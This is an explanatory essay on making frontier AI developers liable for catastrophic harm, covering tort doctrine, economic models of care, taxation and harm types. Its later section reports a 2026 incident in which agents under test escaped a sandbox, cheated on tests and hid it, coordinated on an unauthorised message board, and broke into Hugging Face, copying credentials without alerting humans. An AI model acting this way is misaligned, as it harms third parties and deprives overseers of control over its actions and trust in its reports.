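# Making frontier AI developers liable for catastrophic harm: the case, the design choices and the alternatives

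## Liability, safety rules and licences: the basic terms

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. American examples include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Since about 2023, legislators in the United States have debated how the law should address the chance that one of these models contributes to a disaster. They call this chance catastrophic risk, and their bills define how severe the harm must be. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), now in force, requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a model evading its developer's control.

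Legislators have four main ways to make a company careful. They can let victims sue it after harm, order it to take specific precautions, forbid it to release a model without permission, or make it publish what it knows about the risks. The terms "liable" and "duty of care" sometimes mean something quite different in an AI bill from what they mean in an ordinary lawsuit.

### A lawsuit in five steps

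Tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone has wrongfully harmed them, and it applies to AI without a special statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that tort law covers risky activities by default, so AI developers already have considerable exposure to it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* calls the existing regulation of AI development "anemic" and concludes that, until that changes, tort law will be the main way it is governed.

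In a hypothetical case similar to one used by van der Merwe et al., a developer releases a model without checking whether it will help strangers write malicious software. A criminal with modest skills uses it to build a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm reaches a water company's control system and runs the pumps until they burn out. Replacing them costs $40 million. The developer could have spent $2 million on a safeguard that would have stopped the model from helping. Nobody can find the criminal, so the water company sues the developer.

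It must first show that the developer owed it a *duty* of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. This is usually easy to show for physical injury and property damage. Although the two companies have no contract, the general duty extends to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. California's Civil Code has long held people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", and the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited this provision when it analysed an AI bill in 2024.

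*Breach* means that the developer took less care than it should have. The jury has no statutory list of precautions to apply, so the two sides argue about what a reasonable company would have done. The water company would point to the $2 million safeguard, and to any rival that had installed one. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a departure from the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and a violation of a statute meant to protect people like the victim as even stronger evidence, sometimes conclusive. But a company that has obeyed every regulation can still lose, unless the legislature has provided otherwise.

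The next requirement is *causation*, which raises two questions. The first is whether the damage would have happened anyway. If the criminal could have got an equally good worm from another source, the missing safeguard made no difference. The second is whether the developer should answer for a crime someone else committed. Courts tend to excuse a defendant when the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies might struggle to argue this, since many of them warn publicly about exactly this kind of misuse. But foreseeability is a flexible concept, and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for easily foreseeable misuse. Van der Merwe and his co-authors surveyed the law in 2024 and found little or no case law on developers of general-purpose models. They expected the states to diverge.

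The plaintiff must also have suffered a kind of *harm* that tort law recognises. Ruined pumps qualify, but a flood of false stories before an election probably doesn't. Weil, a law professor who wants AI companies to face much heavier liability than they do now, concedes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could bring a tort suit over such stories.

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff ordinarily has to prove every one of these things, according to *Introduction to Tort Law*, a primer from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. A water company suing with overwhelming evidence of carelessness would recover nothing if it couldn't prove that the carelessness caused its loss.

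If it proves them all, the court turns to *damages*. Compensatory damages aim to put the victim back where it was, so the starting figure is $40 million. Punitive damages come on top and exist to punish or deter. Ordinary carelessness doesn't open the door to them: California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. (One of the more radical proposals in this field, from Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would make them available in some AI cases without any malice or recklessness.)

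Most viable claims settle, and those that don't can take years, occasionally decades, to reach a final judgment. A settlement still costs the defendant money, but it produces no ruling to guide other developers.

### Liability with and without fault

The lawsuit above is a *negligence* claim, in which the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the developer had installed the $2 million safeguard and tested it properly, but the criminal had found a way round it that no reasonable engineer would have anticipated. The water company would then lose its negligence claim and bear the $40 million itself.

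Under *strict liability*, the plaintiff does not have to prove breach, so the developer would have to pay even if it took reasonable care. The plaintiff must still prove that the model caused the damage and that the law compensates that kind of damage, so the developer is far from liable for every harm connected with its product.

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that courts should put frontier AI development in the same class. To decide whether an activity qualifies, judges consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is, and how much good it does. Training frontier models might qualify, since very few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But van der Merwe et al. note that courts rarely add to the list,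 and usually don't apply the doctrine to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their possession. This limit on manufacturers' liability would matter a good deal for models released to the public.

Products liability is also called strict. The Congressional Research Service presents it as a standard example, because a person injured by a defective product need not prove that the seller was careless. In practice, it mixes strict and negligence-like tests, and the mix varies by state. Courts have mostly not treated software as a product unless it came inside a physical one. A drafter who wants strict liability for AI developers would therefore do well to state it explicitly in the statute.

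A *civil penalty*, unlike any of these, is a fine that a public authority recovers for breach of a statute. It can be due even if there is no victim, and if there is one, the money doesn't go to them. Under California's 2025 act, the maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. In the example of the burnt-out pumps, a developer that broke one requirement of the act would owe the state at most a fortieth of what the water company lost, and the company would receive none of it. But the developer would owe the fine even if no criminal had used the model.

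### When each instrument applies, and who decides

Van der Merwe and his co-authors sort legal methods by when they apply. Regulators can require safety practices in advance, they can punish a company for ignoring those requirements, and courts can make the company pay after someone is harmed. Legislators also have to choose who decides what is safe enough.

| Instrument | When it applies | Who sets the standard | What brings a sanction |
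|---|---|---|---|
| Tort liability | After harm | Judges and juries, case by case | Harm for which the developer is legally responsible |
| Prescriptive rule | From the day the rule takes effect | A legislature or agency | Omitting the named precaution, with or without harm |
| Licensing | Before training or release | The licensing authority | Going ahead without approval |
| Transparency duty | At set times, such as a release or an incident | The legislature lists what to disclose; the developer mostly chooses its own precautions | Silence, lateness or a false statement |

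A *prescriptive rule* specifies a precaution that developers must take, such as "Test every model for its ability to write self-copying malicious software before release." An inspector could have enforced that rule against the developer in the example months before any pump failed. Under *licensing*, the company would have needed an official's approval before training or releasing the model, and the official could have refused until the company had done the tests. A *transparency duty* would have let the company choose its tests but required it to publish an account of them, so outsiders might have noticed what was missing.

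Courts impose tort liability after harm has occurred, but its supporters expect the threat of paying damages to make companies take precautions beforehand. A company that expects to pay $40 million for a disaster it could prevent for $2 million has a reason to spend the $2 million, even if no official knows the safeguard exists. How well this works depends on how likely the disaster is, how likely a successful lawsuit is, and whether the company could pay the damages.

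People who agree that the danger is serious disagree about who should decide what precautions developers take. In September 2026 a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the leaders of the US Senate for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies" (ARI, 2026). Weil thinks that developers know their own systems far better than any regulator will, so the law should make them pay for harm and leave the choice of precautions to them. Both positions are compatible with transparency duties, and a liability regime may need them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI companies disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to assign liability properly when something goes wrong. The water company, for example, would struggle to prove that the developer skipped a test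 if it couldn't find out which tests the developer ran.

### Real bills mix them

Almost every serious proposal combines several instruments. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never became law, is the fullest example. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down (a prescriptive rule) and to publish a redacted copy of a written safety protocol (transparency). It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but this was not a licence because no official had to approve a release first. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the attorney general could have sued for civil penalties, compensatory or punitive damages, or a court order. Illinois chose a smaller combination in 2026. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) describes yearly independent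 audits and a duty to write a risk plan.

Familiar legal terms can mislead when liability and regulation are mixed. Senators negotiating a federal bill in September 2026 spoke of a "duty of care", which sounds like the first step in a tort suit. But Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a regulator's power, under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. The drafters would have to decide separately, and expressly, whether victims could also sue for breach of the duty.

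Many proposals centre on making a developer liable for implementing a safety protocol, a phrase with the same ambiguity. A safety protocol (California's statute calls it a frontier AI framework) is the developer's own written plan for testing a model for dangerous abilities and limiting the risk. Liability for implementing one can mean that the state fines a developer for breaking its plan, as under California's 2025 act, or that a developer pays damages for harm that a better plan would have prevented. Anthropic took roughly the second position in a 2024 letter to California legislators, which Weil quotes: a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if a protocol that fell short of best practices or relevant standards materially contributed to it, even if somebody else set the catastrophe off.

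These two readings can give opposite results. Suppose developer A writes a plan that covers every heading the statute lists but includes no test for malicious software. A follows the plan exactly, and its model builds the worm. Developer B writes a demanding plan and skips one of the tests it promised, but no harm results. If the law only fines developers for breaking their plans, A owes nothing and B owes up to $1 million. If it only awards damages for inadequate plans, A faces a claim for $40 million and B faces none.

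A statute can do both. California's act leaves existing legal remedies untouched, so the water company could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against A. Because the act also requires large developers to comply with their own plans, a plaintiff harmed after a lapse like B's could argue that the lapse violated the act and is therefore evidence of negligence. But a bill providing only that developers "shall be liable for failing to implement a safety protocol" leaves a court to guess which of these its drafters intended.

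### A short chronology

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency to a US Senate subcommittee, and in September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He then convened a working group on frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act followed late in 2025, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois act as mirroring the California and New York laws. On 11 September 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate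 known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported federal duty-of-care talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

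## Why catastrophic risk is said to call for liability

The main case for making frontier developers liable comes from economics. An *externality* is a cost that an activity imposes on people outside it, such as the smoke a factory sends over its neighbours' houses. The textbook remedy is to make whoever causes the cost pay it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that a developer collects the revenue from a powerful model while strangers bear most of the risk that it will help terrorists build a bioweapon. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning group, uses the same reasoning in model legislation that would make developers pay for catastrophes caused by their AI models.

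The argument for liability has five premises: developing frontier models creates risks for outsiders, developers do not bear those risks, competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, making developers pay for harm would correct their incentives, and developers know better than anyone else which precautions work. The premise about correcting incentives is theoretical and holds only under certain assumptions, while the other four are empirical claims about how AI companies, courts and markets behave.

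### The premises one by one

The first premise rests partly on the people at risk being outsiders. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that customers hurt by a product can take their business elsewhere. According to Shavell (2008) in *Liability for accidents*, customers who understood the risks perfectly would also pay less for a dangerous product, so its maker would have a reason to improve it even if nobody could sue. The water company with the burnt-out pumps had no such leverage, because it never bought the model. There is already some evidence of trouble reaching outsiders. Ramakrishnan mentions a misaligned model that recently escaped from the company using it internally and caused mischief elsewhere. That incident was far short of a catastrophe, and people disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is.

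Ordinary tort law already exposes developers to some of the risk, so saying that they "do not bear" it is an overstatement. The argument requires only that developers expect to pay for less than the full harm. Victims may fail to prove fault or to trace the damage to a particular model, and the damages may exceed everything the company owns. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adds that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. California's 2025 act doesn't close the gap because it creates no new liability for harm, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out.

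Kierans and colleagues cite earlier research for the view that competition gives AI companies an incentive to race ahead at the expense of thorough safety work. A company that holds a model back for three months of testing may lose customers whether or not the tests find anything. A liability rule covering all its rivals would reduce that disadvantage, because a company that skipped the tests would face higher expected damages. Weil accepts that liability wouldn't remove the competitive pressure entirely. If Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese labs move closer to the frontier, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts someone, no court would make Meta pay for that harm. Tort law also does little about developers that operate abroad, unless countries agree to enforce each other's judgments.

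The case for liability depends heavily on an empirical question, whether large companies take more care when they might have to pay damages, because liability is an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs average a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. He concludes that ordinary insurance would be a better way to compensate people if nobody needed deterring.

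Ramakrishnan rejects strict liability for AI developers but agrees with its supporters that expertise is so concentrated in these companies that society relies on them to work out what the risks are and how to reduce them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows a familiar principle of accident law in placing liability on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. It also warns that where several parties could each help, one that faces no liability may do too little. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts businesses that deploy models from its strict liability, so any legal pressure on them would have to come from negligence and the other claims that the bill leaves intact.

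But the company best placed to find a danger may still prefer not to look for it. Ramakrishnan argues that liability makes this worse, because a developer that tests for a risk and records the results creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Those records can also show that it knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. He thinks strict liability would only partly ease the problem, because proof of bad behaviour would still tend to raise the award. This is a serious difficulty for an argument that relies on developers to discover the right precautions.

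### A model of how much care a developer takes

Suppose a developer chooses a level of care, x, before a release. The care costs c(x), and the chance of a disaster is p(x), which falls as x rises. The disaster would do harm H. If it happens, the developer expects to pay L, the amount a court could actually collect from it multiplied by the chance that a lawsuit succeeds. A developer that counts only its own costs picks x to minimise

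c(x) + p(x)L

while the total cost to everybody, which society would want to minimise, is

c(x) + p(x)H.

When L equals H, the two sums are identical, and the developer chooses the best level of care for society without an official having to specify it. When L is smaller, the developer takes too little care, because it adds a precaution only if the precaution costs less than L times the resulting drop in p(x). Shavell, whose survey sets out this model in slightly different notation, shows that a negligence rule can produce the same level of care, but only if courts work out the best level, observe what the developer did, and set the legal standard correctly. Under strict liability, courts only have to measure the harm.

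Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. The precaution would cut the expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million. It is therefore worth $500 million to society, $200 million more than it costs, but nothing to a developer that will never pay for the harm.

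| What the developer expects to pay if the disaster happens (L) | What the precaution saves the developer, on average | Worth buying for $300 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | No |
| $100 billion | $50 million | No |
| $600 billion | $300 million | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | Yes |

Even a developer that expected to pay $500 billion would skip this precaution. Partial liability works better when cheaper precautions are available. If L were $100 billion, a precaution that halved the risk for $40 million would be worth buying. But a legislature that imposes partial liability can't assume that safety will improve in proportion to it.

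The gap can be much larger than this. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. The host, Daniel Filan, mentions that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them has an expected cost of $80 billion, without counting future generations. A company that considers only its own losses would find this an excellent gamble, even though the expected cost to the world exceeds the expected gain.

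### Developers already fear ruin and disgrace

A company whose model contributed to the deaths of thousands of people would probably lose its customers and investors, and its executives would lose their careers. It might therefore take care even if nobody could sue it.

In the running example, this fear can be given a dollar value. Suppose the developer is worth $400 billion and the disaster would wipe it out. Halving the risk is then worth $200 million to its owners, which is not enough to justify spending $300 million on the precaution. If the company were worth $700 billion, halving the risk would be worth $350 million, and the owners would have reason to pay for the precaution without any liability rule. The objection is therefore strong when the company is very valuable and the harm is roughly equal to its value. It weakens as the harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it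 has. Weil told AXRP that a catastrophe would be "orders of magnitude less bad for them than for the world".

Disgrace also depends partly on liability, so a legislature that removed liability and relied on reputation instead would weaken reputation as a deterrent. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of empirical studies which found that the reputational damage from litigation deterred companies more than the money they lost. Lawsuits cause that damage partly because plaintiffs look for evidence of fault. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, has alleged in court that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of some of its own safety researchers. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. Without a lawsuit, the public might never have heard either account.

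### The risks are speculative

No AI model has caused a trillion dollars of harm, and experts disagree about whether one ever will. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that norms around AI are still forming and that relying on existing tort law would be premature. Weil responds to Frazier in a 2025 essay.

Weil thinks the disagreement is a reason to prefer liability. A legislature has to reach some agreement on how big the danger is before it can impose costly safety rules, because companies start paying to comply straight away. Liability requires no such agreement. Developers pay no damages for a disaster that never comes, but a developer that ignored the pessimists could owe a great deal if they are right. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on the draft report by the experts Governor Newsom had convened, also calls liability promising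 "especially in light of uncertainty". It adds that excessive litigation is least worrying when the event that triggers liability is clear and rare, as with extreme harms.

This is a good but incomplete answer to anyone who fears that the law will burden a harmless technology because of an imaginary danger. Developers might still pay for precautions and legal advice that turn out to be unnecessary. Somebody also has to estimate the probability of harm before the release, and liability gives that job to the developer. Filan pressed Weil on this point. The externality argument assumes that developers understand the risk and neglect it because other people will bear most of the harm, but some developers may not believe in the risk.

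If the developer in the example thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, halving that chance looks worth only $5 million to it, even if it expects to pay the full trillion dollars. Liability has then aligned the developer's incentives perfectly without changing its behavior. Weil called this criticism fair. His remedy is compulsory insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake also has to judge the risk. He concedes that a developer could still release a system that seemed safe given everything anyone knew but proved fatal, and says that no policy short of an outright ban would solve that problem.

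### Benefits that developers do not capture

The worry that liability will stifle innovation has considerable political support. In March 2026, the White House published a framework for federal AI law. The Fulcrum summarises it as recommending that developers not be held responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability that could generate excessive lawsuits. The following month, Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) described an Illinois proposal to protect developers from some suits over large-scale harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. In the care model, such a rule would bring L close to zero for a developer that was merely careless.

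Weil thinks these fears are overstated. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will have strong reasons to invest in it even after paying for the harm it does. And if a project can't cover the cost of its harm, he sees little reason to want it. This second argument fails, though, if the project also does a lot of good that nobody pays the developer for. Ramakrishnan makes this his central objection to strict liability.

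Full liability could lead a developer to cancel a release that would benefit society overall. In the running example, the developer would pay $300 million for the precaution and still face $500 million in expected damages, for a total of $800 million. Suppose the release would earn it $600 million and bring everyone else $1.4 billion in benefits, such as better medical diagnosis. The developer would cancel the release to avoid a $200 million loss, although society would have gained $1.2 billion after costs. Under a negligence rule that worked perfectly, it would buy the precaution, owe no damages and go ahead with the release.

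Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies for AI. Excusing a developer from paying for harm is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one, because it gives the most to the developers that create the most risk. In the example, any payment above $200 million would persuade the developer to go ahead with the release without weakening its incentive to buy the precaution.

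Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could administer this scheme. General-purpose models have so many uses, many of them unforeseen, that an agency would struggle to value their uncaptured benefits. He also doubts that a legislature will enact such a scheme soon, and courts have to decide cases in the meantime.

His other reply is harder to answer. A developer makes countless small decisions about what its model will do, and a general subsidy doesn't affect them. Suppose a user asks for code that could be misused but probably won't be. A developer that must pay for any misuse has a strong reason to make the model refuse, and because it receives the same subsidy either way, the subsidy gives it no reason to let the model help. The same goes for a question about safe doses of a common medicine. Only a subsidy tied to a particular ability in particular circumstances would make a difference, and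 designing one would take a great deal of expertise.

Many of these examples concern everyday harms, which a statute confined to catastrophes would leave to ordinary tort law. The remaining hard cases involve abilities that can both prevent and cause a catastrophe. A model that finds flaws in software could help the water company repair its control system, or help a criminal break into it. Ramakrishnan expects such abilities to spread, and thinks that releasing another capable model may then sometimes help defenders more than attackers. A strictly liable developer would have to pay for the attacks but get no credit for the repairs.

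Weil's case is strongest where a developer can cut the risk without losing much of the benefit, because liability then mostly pushes it to make that cut. If developers could reliably distinguish the criminal from the water company's engineer, much of this objection would disappear. How easily they can do that is a technical question, and the answer probably differs between hacking and biology.

### Why not tax the risk instead?

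A tax is another way to make developers bear a cost they don't currently pay. Weil used to advocate a carbon tax, but he explained to AXRP why he doesn't want the equivalent for AI. A tax suits carbon dioxide because a ton does the same damage whoever emits it, and officials can measure emissions. Suing emitters would be hopeless, because nobody can trace a flood to a particular car. He thinks the opposite is true of AI. There is no unit of risk to tax, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. But when a model does harm, the victim can often identify the system responsible and sue the company behind it.

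Suppose the government taxed the release in the running example at $1 billion, the full expected harm, based on the model's size. The developer would owe $1 billion with or without the $300 million precaution, so it would have no reason to buy the precaution. The tax might stop the release but could not make it safer. To reward the precaution properly, the government would have to cut the tax by $500 million when the developer installed it, and to do that it would need to know how much risk the precaution removes. Weil notes that officials who could assess the risk that well might simply decide whether to allow the release.

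Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, argues more generally that taxes fail to reflect everything that affects expected harm, whereas courts imposing liability only have to assess the harm that occurred. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution*, suggests that this kind of comparison helps explain why liability is so much more common than taxation, except for pollution. But some of those who cause harm are never sued, so he recommends using liability to the full and adding a tax to make up the shortfall.

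For a catastrophe, the shortfall could be most of the harm. If the developer in the example expected to pay $400 billion of the $1 trillion, the precaution would be worth $200 million to it. A tax would have to supply the missing $100 million of incentive by charging less to developers that had taken the precaution. Officials would then again need the knowledge that liability was supposed to make unnecessary. A tax does have an advantage at this scale because, as Shavell notes in his earlier survey, it is based on expected harm and so can work on a company that could never pay for the actual disaster. Weil's preference for liability therefore depends on finding another way to charge for harms of that size, and he proposes awarding punitive damages after near misses.

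## Sorting the harms: cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control

The economists' model of care represents the harm from a disaster as a single number, H. A court would also have to ask who did the damage, whether a particular model contributed to it, and what the developer could have done. The answers differ greatly among cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so a liability rule that suits one of them may do very little about another.

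### A criminal with a capable model

When a criminal uses a model to attack a water company, the developer's responsibility depends partly on how much the model added. This is hard to judge because criminals were breaking into control systems long before they had AI. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that AI is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on these systems, but not necessarily inventing new ones. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his example of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI system directed an attacker towards the control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

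If the utility had kept the default passwords and the attack had worked, the developer could have blamed the utility, and most American courts reduce an award by the victim's share of the fault. The developer could also have argued that another model would have worked just as well. That argument gets stronger as other models catch up. Open-source models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the leading closed ones (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*), so a closed model may be criminals' only source of a dangerous ability for just a few months. After that, a victim will struggle to show that better safeguards on the closed model would have made any difference.

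How easily the attack can be traced depends on where the model was running. If the criminal used it through the developer's service, the developer may have records of the account and the conversation, which a court can order it to produce. If the criminal downloaded the model, there may be no such records. Perrigo adds that users can sometimes remove the guardrails from open-source models.

A developer can guard against misuse of the models it hosts by training them to refuse dangerous requests, closing suspicious accounts, and running automated filters called classifiers. OpenAI's public products have classifiers meant to stop high-risk hacking, according to a court complaint quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But potential victims control some of the best precautions, as the Monterrey utility did, so a liability rule for this kind of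 harm has to leave them a reason to take steps such as changing their passwords.

In other respects cyberattacks suit tort law fairly well. Most of the damage is financial, and small attacks are common, so courts and insurers would probably see many modest claims before an enormous one.

### Help with a weapon

A biological attack also starts with a malicious person, but it would be much harder to trace to a model. Months might pass between a conversation with the model and the release of a pathogen. The attacker would need materials and laboratory skill as well as advice, and might consult several models and many published papers. If the attacker died or was never found, the only evidence that a model had helped might be on the developer's servers, where nobody outside the company would know to look.

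Compensation would also be close to hopeless. At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths come to $1 trillion, the same amount of harm as in the running example. No developer could be counted on to pay that.

With weapons, smaller incidents are less likely to come before a catastrophe. A pathogen that spreads could go from no victims to thousands in a single event. The closest thing to a minor incident is probably a failed plot or a blocked request, which often only the developer would see.

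Much of the evidence about biological risk comes from developers' own tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies used automated monitors to screen conversations for dangerous biology. These decisions show that the companies took the danger seriously, but they are weak evidence of how likely an attack is. In a lawsuit, they would matter mostly as further evidence that the misuse was foreseeable.

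### A model that nobody told to attack

Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's wishes and escapes the developer's supervision. There may be no criminal to share the blame. If the developer hasn't released the model yet, the developer is also its only user. It decides how to train and monitor the model, which computers to run it on, and when to shut it down. Outsiders control very little beyond the security of their own systems.

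A developer might still argue that the model acted by itself, but not in California. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

There have already been many small incidents involving agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In a complaint, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of troubling behavior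 by agents. These counts surely use different definitions, and neither measures how many outsiders were harmed, but they suggest that courts would have cases to learn from well before a catastrophe.

| | Cyberattack by a criminal | Biological or similar weapon | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | A person, with the model's help | A person, with the model's help | The model, often while the developer is its only user |
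| Can the victim trace the harm to one model? | Often, if the developer hosts the model; rarely, if the criminal downloaded it | Probably not, unless the developer's records reveal it | Usually, while the developer's logs survive |
| Could the developer pay? | Yes for most attacks, but not for the worst | Probably not | Yes for small incidents; no for an extreme one |
| Do smaller incidents come first? | Yes, constantly | Perhaps only failed plots and blocked requests | Yes, though many stay inside the company |
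| What does the developer control? | Refusals, classifiers and accounts; victims control their own security | Refusals, classifiers and training data; suppliers control materials | Nearly everything: training, isolation, monitoring and shutdown |

In principle, loss of control is the easiest of the three harms for a liability rule to cover, at least until the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. A water company would have a stronger case against a developer whose own agents had wrecked its pumps than against one whose customer had used its model to wreck them.

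### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it had put them in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to the complaint quoted in Bot Mutiny, OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers it uses on its public products.

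Chris Painter is the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He told the Senate that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. About 1,200 of them joined a message board that they had no permission to create, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He described the break-in as "just an offshoot" of this larger effort.

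OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, gives the dates from OpenAI's technical report. An internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. According to the complaint, OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and restarted the evaluations two days later, after which the agents quickly built a new message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that OpenAI finally dealt with the problem after an attack on its own systems on 19 July. It announced the incident two days later.

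The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories along with passwords or similar credentials. Hugging Face said that the agents also accessed five customer datasets but didn't affect any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data. It may have meant its own customers' data, which would make the two statements compatible.

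In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models. It attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that it used only internally, and says that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Its technical report also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Hugging Face's own investigation suggested that the agents broke in to look for the answers to the test.

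Outsiders could check part of this account. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The complaint quotes their finding that some agents, in their written reasoning, described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical". None of these agents tried to alert a human.

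A plaintiff alleging negligence would have plenty of evidence, because OpenAI had warnings and did not turn on a safeguard it already had. Mowshowitz writes of that safeguard that "production guardrails would have caught this whole HuggingFace attack". But the importance of a warning is easier to see afterwards. In its report, OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. A jury would have to decide whether a reasonable company, knowing only what OpenAI's staff knew in June, would have stopped the evaluation then.

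### Two lawsuits, neither by the victim

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing its agents to do so. LASST relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

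The word "knowingly" could be a serious obstacle. Section 1714.46 removes a defense but doesn't prove what anybody at OpenAI knew. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The warnings in May and June support this allegation, but knowing that agents can reach the internet is less than knowing that they will break into another company.

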